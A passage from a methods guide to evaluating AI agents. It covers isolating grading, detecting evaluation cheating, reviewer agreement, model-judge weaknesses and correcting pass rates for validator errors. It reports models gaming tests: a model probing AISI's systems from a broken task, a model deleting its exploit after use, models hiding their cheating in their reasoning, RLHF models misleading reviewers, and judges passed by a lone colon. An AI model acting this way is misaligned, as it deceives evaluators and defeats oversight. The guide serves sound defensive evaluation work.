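A good first step is to grade in a separate environment, which means saving the agent's work, applying it to a fresh copy of the project, and running the validator there. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, rebuilds each program from its source code and ignores any finished version the agent left behind. It also runs the program under an account that cannot change the score or read the expected outputs. Isolation also protects the tester. During one AISI test that a set-up error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

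The next step is to keep answers out of the agent's reach. Evaluators should remove later versions of the code from the project's history, delete reference answers from the environment, and check what the agent's passwords and tokens give it access to. Dan and colleagues also block every network connection except the one to the model. This is sensible for tasks that involve repairing old bugs, but some other tasks need the web. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the right level of access depends on the task. CAISI chose to run its coding tests fully offline, but to allow software installation and approved sites in its hacking tests. None of these measures prevents a model from reproducing a solution from its training data.

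Evaluators should treat everything the system produces as untrusted, including its code, its logs and any text that a model judge will read. *Multi-step SWE* changes some values in public tests so that an agent can't pass by copying the published outputs. It also attacked its own validators before using them.

The fourth safeguard is to run an agent that does nothing. This takes little effort and would have exposed the impossible tasks in τ-bench that an idle agent passes. On the 642 repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks, an empty patch always fails and the gold patch always passes. The test doesn't detect tampering, so it can't replace the first three safeguards.

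The trajectories of attempts that passed are worth reading after the real runs, because the final files may not be enough to reveal cheating. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a model that deleted its exploit after using it. In CAISI's procedure, three AI models read each trajectory and rate their confidence that it contains cheating from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed each successful one. The AI reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating.

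Even careful reading misses some cases, such as when a model remembers a solution and the record therefore shows no search for it. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. When asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI and CAISI warn that their AI reviewers may also overlook cases. Reviewers who read only the passes will miss deliberate failures, so the sample should include some unexpected fails.

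Comparing scores across benchmarks can reveal what a reader overlooks. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the SWE-Bench Pro score of one of the company's models jumped by 20% over a weekend of training. Other benchmarks showed no similar jump, so the staff looked for an exploit and found one.

Evaluators should publish their rules on what counts as cheating and put the parts that concern the system in the task instructions. CAISI once told models not to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, although it thought downloading the program's source code was reasonable. It now allows the download and forbids searching for details of the flaw or code that exploits it. The clearer instructions also reduced false alarms in its trajectory reviews. CAISI had also been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it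 without, and it learned of the difference only by reading their transcripts. Evaluators should therefore publish each score with a description of the system's access, the number of attempts flagged for cheating, and the result under each reasonable way of counting those attempts.

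## Getting reliable verdicts from reviewers

A faulty validator makes the same mistake every time, so someone can find and fix it, but human reviewers are less predictable. In a study described in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), people answered 25 safety questions about each chatbot conversation they read, and 19 of them later rated some of the same conversations again. Eleven of the 19 contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. A careful procedure can reduce this variation and measure how much remains.

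### A procedure for human review

Reviewers should be people who do the kind of work they are judging. An outsider can see that a legal memo is clearly written but may not notice that it relies on a repealed law. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and other experts in the same occupation graded the results.

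Testers should also hide who produced the work. For GDPval, OpenAI gave graders unlabelled files and removed the models' names from the file names, but some models were still recognisable by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. To check how well the blinding worked, testers can ask reviewers afterwards to guess who produced each item.

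Next, the tester should put the standard in writing and check that reviewers can apply it. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, 32 annotators each took a practice test of 100 items and had to score 95% before starting. A written standard doesn't guarantee agreement, however. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), people scored answers from 1 to 5 using a rubric, an example of a perfect answer and half an hour of training. Two annotators gave the same score only 52.2% of the time and differed by at least two points 17.1% of the time. Testers should check for such disagreement in a trial, while they still have time to rewrite the rubric.

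Reviewers should record their verdicts before discussing them. Otherwise the most confident person may persuade the rest, and the tester won't see the disagreements that show where the standard was unclear. An automatic system's output can influence reviewers in a similar way. According to Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025*, people reviewing translations did better when they started from a good automatic system's list of errors than when they started from nothing. But when the researchers added a few fake errors to the list, a minority of reviewers kept around 80% of the fake ones.

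The fake errors also show why testers should mix in work known to be good and work known to be bad. They need both, because a reviewer who rejects everything will judge all the bad work correctly. Without the 68% acceptance rate for human patches, for example, readers of METR's study might have blamed the models for every rejection. A few duplicates will also reveal reviewers who contradict themselves.

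Finally, before anyone sees the work, the tester should decide how to settle disagreements between reviewers. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, two people labelled each paper and a third decided whenever they disagreed. Another rule is to fail the work if either reviewer objects, which reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Requiring two automatic checks to both pass has the same effect. Whatever the rule, the original verdicts are worth keeping because the tester needs them to measure agreement.

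### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can be misleading when most work passes, because two people who pass nearly everything will usually agree even if they barely look. *Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept the same pass rate but chose the passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example with invented numbers, two pairs of reviewers each judge 100 attempts.

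| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass it | 45 | 85 |
| Both fail it | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first reviewer passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second reviewer passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% |
| Kappa | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

Both pairs agree on 90 of 100 attempts. But in pair B, 15 attempts received a fail from at least one reviewer, and only five of those received a fail from both. If the purpose of the review is to catch faulty work, pair B is much less reliable than its 90% agreement suggests.

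In real reviews, kappa can be lower even when raw agreement is higher. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, annotators agreed on 89.8% of labels for the main question, with a kappa of 0.87. On another question they agreed 95.8% of the time, but kappa was only about 0.72. *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), a study of searching engineering documents, reports two pairs of raters who agreed on 76.7% and 77.2% of items, with kappas of 0.51 and 0.36. Because kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is, testers should publish it with the raw agreement and each reviewer's pass rate.

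Two reviewers can agree on every verdict and still be wrong about any number of them. If neither opens the spreadsheet attached to a report, for example, both may pass the report even though it misquotes the spreadsheet. Disagreement, however, sets a minimum on their errors. If they disagree on 30 of 100 pass/fail verdicts that have a right answer, one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates average at least 15%.

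Agreement among models is not enough to show that their verdicts are correct. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy study, two human annotators labelled 90 items using only papers' abstracts, and their kappa was 0.17. Five language models labelled the same items, and every pair of models agreed more strongly than any model did with a human. The human labels were too inconsistent to be used to judge whether the models were right. One annotator was not an expert and the other was a professional annotation team, so astronomers might have agreed more.

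### How many reviewers each item needs

If three reviewers are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. But the same budget then covers only a third as many items. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025).

They used collections of human ratings on subjective questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, to simulate two models, one whose answers followed the same pattern as people's and one with errors added. They tried many combinations of *N*, the number of items, and *K*, the number of raters per item. For each measure of performance, they looked for the smallest total number of ratings (*N* × *K*) at which a statistical test could detect that the first model was better.

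The table shows their results on how often a model matches the majority verdict and how closely it matches the full spread of opinion on each item.

| Ratings used | Majority verdict: total ratings (raters per item) | Spread of opinion: total ratings (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness, with raters from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
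| Tweets about jobs, five categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, twelve categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For the majority verdict, one or two raters per item worked best in every case except the last. Pandita and colleagues explain that adding raters makes the majority more stable, which raises the weaker model's score as well as the stronger one's, while using fewer items makes both scores noisier. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, the better model scored higher in 86% of runs with one rater per item, but in only 23% with 250 raters on each of ten items, presumably because the two models often tied.

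In Google's own summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) warn that one to five raters per item are often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the tester divides them well. This is good advice for measuring the range of opinion. But comparing two systems' pass rates is closer to measuring the majority verdict, so extra money is usually better spent on more tasks. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise reports that one rating per document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. Extra reviewers are more useful when a single verdict matters in itself, such as when deciding whether a reference answer is correct.

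The exact numbers should be treated with caution, because Pandita and colleagues couldn't afford to test their results on newly collected ratings and their simulation treated every rating as independent. In practice, each rater judges many items, and a severe rater is severe on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, took this into account. For toxic comments, the number of ratings needed for the majority verdict rose from 500 to 2,500. For chatbot safety, the best result used 5,000 ratings with 40 raters per item, compared with 1,000 ratings and one rater per item in the original study. A tester can at least divide the items among several reviewers, so that one severe reviewer affects fewer of them.

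### Experts and a model judge on the same work

GDPval shows how much experts disagree even when the tester chooses them carefully and pays them. On its 220 public tasks, graders compared an AI system's work with a professional's and either picked the better one or called a tie. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, or about $86 of working time at typical wages. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to build a cheaper automated judge that makes the same comparisons.

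Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time and with the model judge 65.7% of the time. They gave half credit when one grader called a tie and the other didn't, and they did not correct for chance. Two graders who picked winners by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Against that baseline, agreement beyond chance is about 0.42 among experts and 0.31 between experts and the judge, on the same scale as kappa. The gap of five percentage points is about a quarter of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

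The model judge agreed less with experts about strong OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. Experts also agreed less with each other about stronger models, whose work was harder to distinguish from a professional's. Review may therefore become less reliable as systems improve.

Some of the disagreement is about taste, since graders could consider layout and style as well as accuracy. Work can also lose a comparison and still be good enough to pass. OpenAI asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. In 23% of these ratings they preferred the model's work after all, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". Much of the losing work might therefore have passed if graders had been asked only whether it was good enough to use.

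### What reviewers miss

Reviewers get tired, and long outputs make this worse. Someone reading a thirtieth report will probably skim parts of it, and one wrong cell in a large spreadsheet is easy to miss even when the reviewer is rested. Short sessions help, as does giving each reviewer the work in a different random order, so that one system's work doesn't always come last. Testers can also divide long work into sections and ask a specific question about each. Programs should check totals and page limits so that reviewers can concentrate on the reasoning.

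Wrong answers can also be persuasive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that people approve of, which may not be the correct ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after this training. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks, and from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance, on questions with written arguments. After the training, people approved of more answers, though the answers weren't necessarily more correct, and people were more confident in their wrong judgements.

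The training reward was an imperfect measure of correctness. A model trained with an accurate reward misled people far less often. A company that trains a model on reviewers' approval should therefore be especially careful about using similar reviewers to test it.

These experiments used models that are now old. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether persuasive writing also influences AI reviewers by rewriting papers in different styles and comparing the ratings. With OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the reviewer, using the average of three reviews for each paper changed the estimated effects of style by a mean of only 0.04 rating points. So if a model judge responds to style, repeating the review is unlikely to correct for it.

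Giving reviewers something to check is a better defence against persuasion. Reviewers can run the code, open the cited source or compare the answer with a reference, and the rubric can require them to identify the evidence for each verdict. They should also judge the work before reading the system's own account of how well it did.

### Model judges as reviewers

A language model can read a long report in seconds, costs little and doesn't tire, so it can review every attempt when people would have time for only a sample. But this is not much help if the model passes too many attempts that should fail.

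*Checking the Checkers* reports that model judges tend to pass wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of correct ones. Other judges are too strict. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics, passed only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

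Some automated judges show no strong tendency to be stricter or more lenient than people. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether assistants offer useful help beyond what the user requested, compared verdicts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with the majority view of at least three people. The majority was stricter than GPT-5.4 on five of the 45 items and more lenient on 11. Testers should therefore measure their chosen judge on the task they plan to use it for.

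Some judges even pass an answer with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a colon alone, or an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", could earn a pass. According to *Checking the Checkers*, such inputs fooled Meta's Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, OpenAI's GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. All three are old models, but larger judges were not consistently harder to fool than smaller ones, so a newer judge needs the same test. Submitting an empty answer, a colon and a stock opening takes a few minutes, and the judge should fail all three.

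### Why a panel of judges helps less than expected

An obvious remedy, taking a majority vote among several judges, works well if their mistakes are independent, but they often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven companies. Each model had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people.

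To measure how much information the panel added, Kohli calculated its effective number of independent votes:

*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

*k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, *φ* is 0 and every vote counts in full. If the judges all make the same errors, *φ* is 1 and the panel counts as one vote. The measured correlation for the nine judges was 0.391, so their votes were equal to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equal to only about 2.6 independent votes.

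The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though a tester needs trusted answers to find out which judge is best. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of the verdicts marked wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the right choice is less open to dispute.

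Newer judges are more accurate, but their errors are also more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested several panels on the same 400 RewardBench pairs. Its leading models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, xAI's Grok 4.5 and three of Google's Gemini models.

| Panel | Average accuracy of each judge | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
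|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All six, plus the five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. Adding the small models helped because they made different mistakes, but the most accurate panel still had the fewest effective votes. On a second data set, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%. To find out which panel works for a particular task, a tester has to try the panels on items with trusted answers.

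Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. If ten judges vote on 100 tasks, treating the 1,000 votes as independent observations exaggerates the evidence. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, treating votes as independent produced a "significant" difference between two systems that disappeared when they counted each task once. The statistical test should therefore treat each task, rather than each vote, as one observation. Testers should include unanimous verdicts as well as split ones among those that people check.

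### When a judge does better than a rule

Despite these weaknesses, a model judge can sometimes match or beat a fixed rule, especially when a correct answer can be written in many ways. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. In one audit of 226,000 answers that such checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct. On the science questions, a judge that wrongly rejects one correct answer in six would be a large improvement, provided it doesn't accept too many wrong ones.

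The judge's task should be as narrow as possible. Zheng and Hsu's judge, which recovered most of the correct answers their validator missed, only had to compare a number with a reference. GDPval's judge had the much harder job of deciding which of two professional documents was better. For tasks between these two, a tester can often replace a general question such as "Is this report good?" with several that have definite answers, such as whether the report states its sample size and whether its conclusion matches its table.

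For harder judgements, models can still do much of the searching, as AI agents did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. The model can read everything, but a person makes the final decision and should check the evidence the model cites before accepting its verdict.

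## Measuring a validator's errors and correcting the pass rate

A tester who knows how often a check wrongly passes or fails work can estimate how many attempts really succeeded. To measure those error rates, the tester first runs the check on cases whose correct verdict is known, then has people judge a sample of real attempts.

### Testing the check on built cases

MiniWeb is a set of 65 imitation websites with 369 tasks for web-browsing agents. Its developers, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, had recorded people doing each task. From each of 183 recordings they built three cases:

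- the full recording, which should pass;
- a *near miss*, which stops just before the last required step and gives no answer;
- an empty attempt, with no actions and no answer.

The validators gave the right verdict in 98.9% of the 549 cases, but most of these cases were easy. The validators rejected every empty attempt. They were also bound to pass every full recording, because the researchers had already removed 119 recordings that the validators rejected. Some of those were incomplete or out of date, but removing them all meant that the test excluded any false rejections among them. The near misses were the informative cases, and the validators wrongly passed 6 of the 182.

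A validator that marks against a rubric needs to be tested on each criterion. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents MBABench-2.0, a benchmark in which agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. A model judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol marks 109 of the rubric's 129 criteria, such as whether row labels are clear. For each of the 109, the researchers adapted a finished spreadsheet into two versions, one that clearly satisfied the criterion and one with a definite but not obvious fault. The judge marked each version three times. Experts then marked 12 real attempts, which gave 1,152 verdicts to compare with the judge's.

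| Judge's error | Built examples | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Marks a satisfied criterion as violated (false rejection) | 0.31% | 1.82% |
| Marks a violated criterion as satisfied (false acceptance) | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Both error rates were several times higher on real work than on built cases, probably because agents make messier mistakes than the ones people plant. Built cases are an easy way to find definite faults in a check, but the error rates estimated from them are too low.

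If the judge errs on 1.82% of criteria and its errors are independent, a perfect spreadsheet would pass all 109 criteria only about 13% of the time. Poeltl and colleagues therefore allow a few violations at each level of importance, which raises that rate to about 95%. This also lets some faulty spreadsheets pass, so they treat their pass rates, 16% for the best agent, as upper bounds.

### Reading both passes and fails

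Pham-Dinh and colleagues also had a person judge 120 real attempts without seeing the automatic verdicts. MiniWeb grades every attempt with both a validator and a model judge, and half the sample came from the 7% of attempts on which the two disagreed. Oversampling these attempts finds errors faster, but the tester must weight each group by its share of all attempts. The validators were right on 78 of the 120 attempts, or 65%. The weighted estimate was 88.9%.

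The weighted counts also imply that the validators rejected about a quarter of the correct work. This estimate is rough, because more than half of it comes from three attempts that both automatic graders failed and the person passed. But the built cases could not have shown that the validators were rejecting correct work.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit. It is a benchmark of agents that use outside tools such as databases and web services, and its validator checks the record of each attempt for the effects the task requires. Annotators reviewed all 750 results from one model and filled in 975 cards, so some results count more than once.

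| | People pass it | People fail it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Validator passes it** | 488 | 26 | 514 |
| **Validator fails it** | 230 | 231 | 461 |
| **Total** | 718 | 257 | 975 |

Treating the human verdicts as correct gives four figures:

- sensitivity is 488 / 718 = 68.0%;
- specificity is 231 / 257 = 89.9%;
- the validator's pass rate is 514 / 975 = 52.7%;
- the human pass rate is 718 / 975 = 73.6%.

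If the annotators had read only the passes, they would have confirmed 94.9% of them, concluded that the validator was excellent, and lowered the pass rate from 52.7% to 50.1%. If they had read only the fails, they would have overturned half of them and raised the pass rate to 76.3%. A tester can avoid both mistakes by sampling passes and fails separately and weighting each result by its share of the verdicts, which gives 52.7% × 94.9% + 47.3% × 49.9% = 73.6%.

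The validator passed 26 of 257 wrong runs, or about one in ten. These make up a small share of its passes only because this model was usually right, so the 94.9% doesn't show that the validator almost never passes a wrong run, as Kamiński and colleagues infer.

### Is it acceptable to err on one side?

Kamiński and colleagues defend the imbalance as deliberate. They think the error that would threaten the benchmark is passing a run that a person would reject, which happened on only 26 cards. The validator passes a run only when the required effects are demonstrably present, so it sometimes fails an agent that took a valid but unexpected route. They advise reading the scores as lower bounds on what models can do.

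This is a reasonable defence for the audited model, whose score was about 21 points too low. It is weaker for models that rarely succeed, because the validator then has more faulty work to pass by mistake. With the error rates from this audit, the score is too high whenever the true success rate is below 24%, and 13 of the benchmark's 24 models have published scores below that.

Those published scores count a task as passed only if all three attempts pass, which should make false acceptances rarer. Nobody has measured the validator's errors on the weaker models, so their scores may still be lower bounds, but the audit doesn't show that they are.

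### The correction formula

If the true success rate is θ, the validator's passes come from correct work that it accepts and faulty work that it wrongly accepts:

observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

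For DynamicMCPBench, the corrected pass rate is (0.527 + 0.899 − 1) / (0.680 + 0.899 − 1) = 0.426 / 0.579, or 73.6%. This matches the human pass rate, but that only checks the algebra, because the error rates came from the same cards. The formula is useful for attempts that nobody has read.

The formula's denominator, called *J*, is one minus the false-acceptance rate minus the false-rejection rate. It measures how well the validator's verdicts distinguish good work from bad. *J* is 1 for a perfect validator and 0 for a coin toss, in which case correction is impossible because the formula would divide by zero. If specificity is 100%, the formula reduces to dividing the observed pass rate by sensitivity, as METR did with its acceptance rate for human patches.

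### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The error rates are themselves estimates, and the correction magnifies any mistake in them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*²

The pass rate, *p*, is measured on *n* attempts that only the check has judged. Specificity, *q*₀, is estimated from *m*₀ faulty attempts that people have read, and sensitivity, *q*₁, from *m*₁ correct ones. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate.

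Suppose people read 200 random attempts, find 147 correct and 53 faulty, and measure the same validator error rates as in DynamicMCPBench. The validator alone judges another 1,000 attempts. The corrected pass rate is 73.6%, plus or minus 12 percentage points. Running the validator on a million more attempts would only reduce the margin to about 10 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 attempts that people read.

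The tester would do better to use the 200 human verdicts alone, which give the success rate to within 6 points. The correction is less precise because it uses those verdicts only to measure the validator's errors, not to estimate the success rate itself.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats using human verdicts alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even with unlimited automatic verdicts. None of the seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

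*Prediction-powered inference* uses the human verdicts for both purposes. In a version called PPI++, the estimate is

human pass rate in the sample + λ × (check's pass rate on the other attempts − check's pass rate in the sample)

If the validator passes 50% of the sample but 52.7% of the other attempts, the sample was probably a little harder than average, so the estimate moves up. The multiplier λ depends on how informative the validator is. If the validator is useless, λ is zero and the estimate is just the human pass rate. In the example above, PPI++ would narrow the uncertainty from 6 points to about 5. A more accurate validator would narrow it further.

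When the formulas don't fit the data, a tester can use a *bootstrap*, which redraws the data at random many times and records how much the answer varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this to a judge that decides whether two comments on a scientific paper make similar points. Each of the 10,000 rounds redraws whole papers, because comments on the same paper are related. It also redraws the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

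No formula helps much when there are too few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate was based on three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates that used it were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations in which people confirmed 23, and the correction can't recover defects from a count of zero.

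A plausible corrected figure can also be too uncertain to use. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correction reduced a difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The paper concludes that such a result can't support a headline claim.

### When a new system makes different mistakes

The Rogan–Gladen correction does have one advantage over PPI++, in that the tester can measure the check's error rates on one system and reuse them for another. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new system succeeds much more or much less often than the first, provided the check's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

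Error rates measured on one agent may not hold for another. DynamicMCPBench replays recorded responses from its tools, so an agent that tries a route absent from the recording gets an error. A new agent might be right 73.6% of the time, like the one in the audit, but take unusual routes so often that the validator accepts only 50% of its correct work. Its raw pass rate would be 39.5%, about 13 points below the first agent's. Correcting it with the old error rates would give 50.7%, which is 23 points below the first agent's corrected rate. The correction widens the gap between two equally good agents because it divides by *J*, which is less than 1.

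*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this with real models. It used two model judges to compare Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma's actual accuracy was 4.8 points higher.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
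| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

When it used the same error rates for both models, the correction wrongly put Qwen far ahead, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence but left intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ picked the right model but exaggerated its lead. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with *J* values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

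Fiedler therefore recommends measuring *J* separately for each system before using shared error rates to correct pass rates. Similar values are reassuring but don't guarantee an accurate correction. On mathematics questions, the differences in *J* were small enough to be due to chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 5.7 to 8.9 points.

Kamiński and colleagues audited only one of their 24 models. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the validator's strictness lowers every score equally or changes the order of the models.

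### When success is rare

Suppose a system makes 1,000 attempts at very hard problems and only 20 are correct. The check has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which is better than many of the checks described so far.

- It passes 19 of the 20 correct attempts.
- It also passes 49 of the 980 faulty ones.

That makes 68 passes, of which 19 (28%) are real. The observed pass rate of 6.8% is more than three times the true rate of 2%. The correction recovers the true rate, (0.068 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 0.02, but it doesn't identify which passes are real.

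The corrected rate is also sensitive here to small errors in estimating specificity. If the tester estimates specificity at 95% but it is really 93%, at least 69 of the 980 faulty attempts would be expected to pass, which is more than all the passes observed. Measuring specificity that precisely requires many faulty attempts, and adding correct ones hardly helps. Specificity would have to be about 98% for half the passes to come from correct attempts.

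Reading all 68 passes is usually the better solution. It takes far less work than reading all 1,000 attempts and finds every correct attempt except the one the check rejected. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 18 correct attempts and two or three faulty ones, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's.

### Picking the best of many attempts

Developers often let a system try a task many times and keep an attempt that passes. The table uses the same invented rates for this strategy, assuming that each attempt has a 2% chance of being correct and that the check's errors are independent.

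| Attempts per task | At least one is correct | At least one passes | The chosen pass is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 51% | 14% |
| 100 | 87% | 99.9% | 28% |

With 100 attempts, the system almost always has a passing answer to submit, but that answer is wrong 72% of the time. Further attempts can't raise the share of correct submissions above 28%, because they add correct and faulty passes in the same proportion. Counting every task with at least one pass as a success would give a success rate near 100%.

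Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the problem is worst on the hardest ones. If a system can't solve a task at all, every pass is false, and it has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one in 100 attempts. If the check always judges the same answer the same way, repeating a rejected wrong answer never produces a false pass, but the system only has to find a wrong answer that the check accepts once.

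Choosing among systems causes a similar bias. A developer who tests 50 versions of an agent and keeps the highest scorer will tend to choose one whose mistakes the validator misses. Testing the winner on new tasks removes the part of its lead that was due to luck, but the same validator will miss the same kinds of mistake again. A person or a different kind of validator should therefore check a sample of the winner's work.

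### What to report beside a pass rate

A reader needs enough information to redo the correction or decide that it isn't worth doing. Fiedler's checklist for model judges covers much of this, and most of it also applies to validators.

- **The raw pass rate**, with the number of tasks and attempts, and any tasks known to be broken.
- **Sensitivity and specificity, with the counts behind them.** "68.0% (488 of 718)" shows how far to trust the figure. Overall bias is not enough, because errors can cancel: in the study of recommenders, the judge made 24 errors that together moved the rate by only four points.
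- **Where the human verdicts came from.** This means which systems' attempts people read, how the tester sampled passes and fails, whether the reviewers could see the automatic verdict, and how well they agreed, with kappa if possible.
- **The corrected rate, its interval and the method.** The interval should include the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the pass rate.
- **Separate error rates for each system in a comparison**, with the difference in *J* and its interval. If *J* is low or differs widely, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable answer.
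- **How many attempts the system had and who chose the one that counts.** If a validator chose it, the report should also give the share of chosen attempts that people found correct.

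## Using a validator as a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on a validator's verdicts, became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model. Most open reasoning models now depend on it. *Checking the Checkers* reviews 58 studies of validator errors in RLVR and concludes that the damage depends less on how many mistakes a validator makes than on whether the model can learn to cause them.

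### From verdicts to a training signal

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One training step works as follows.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. The validator gives each answer a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the answer's *advantage*: (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
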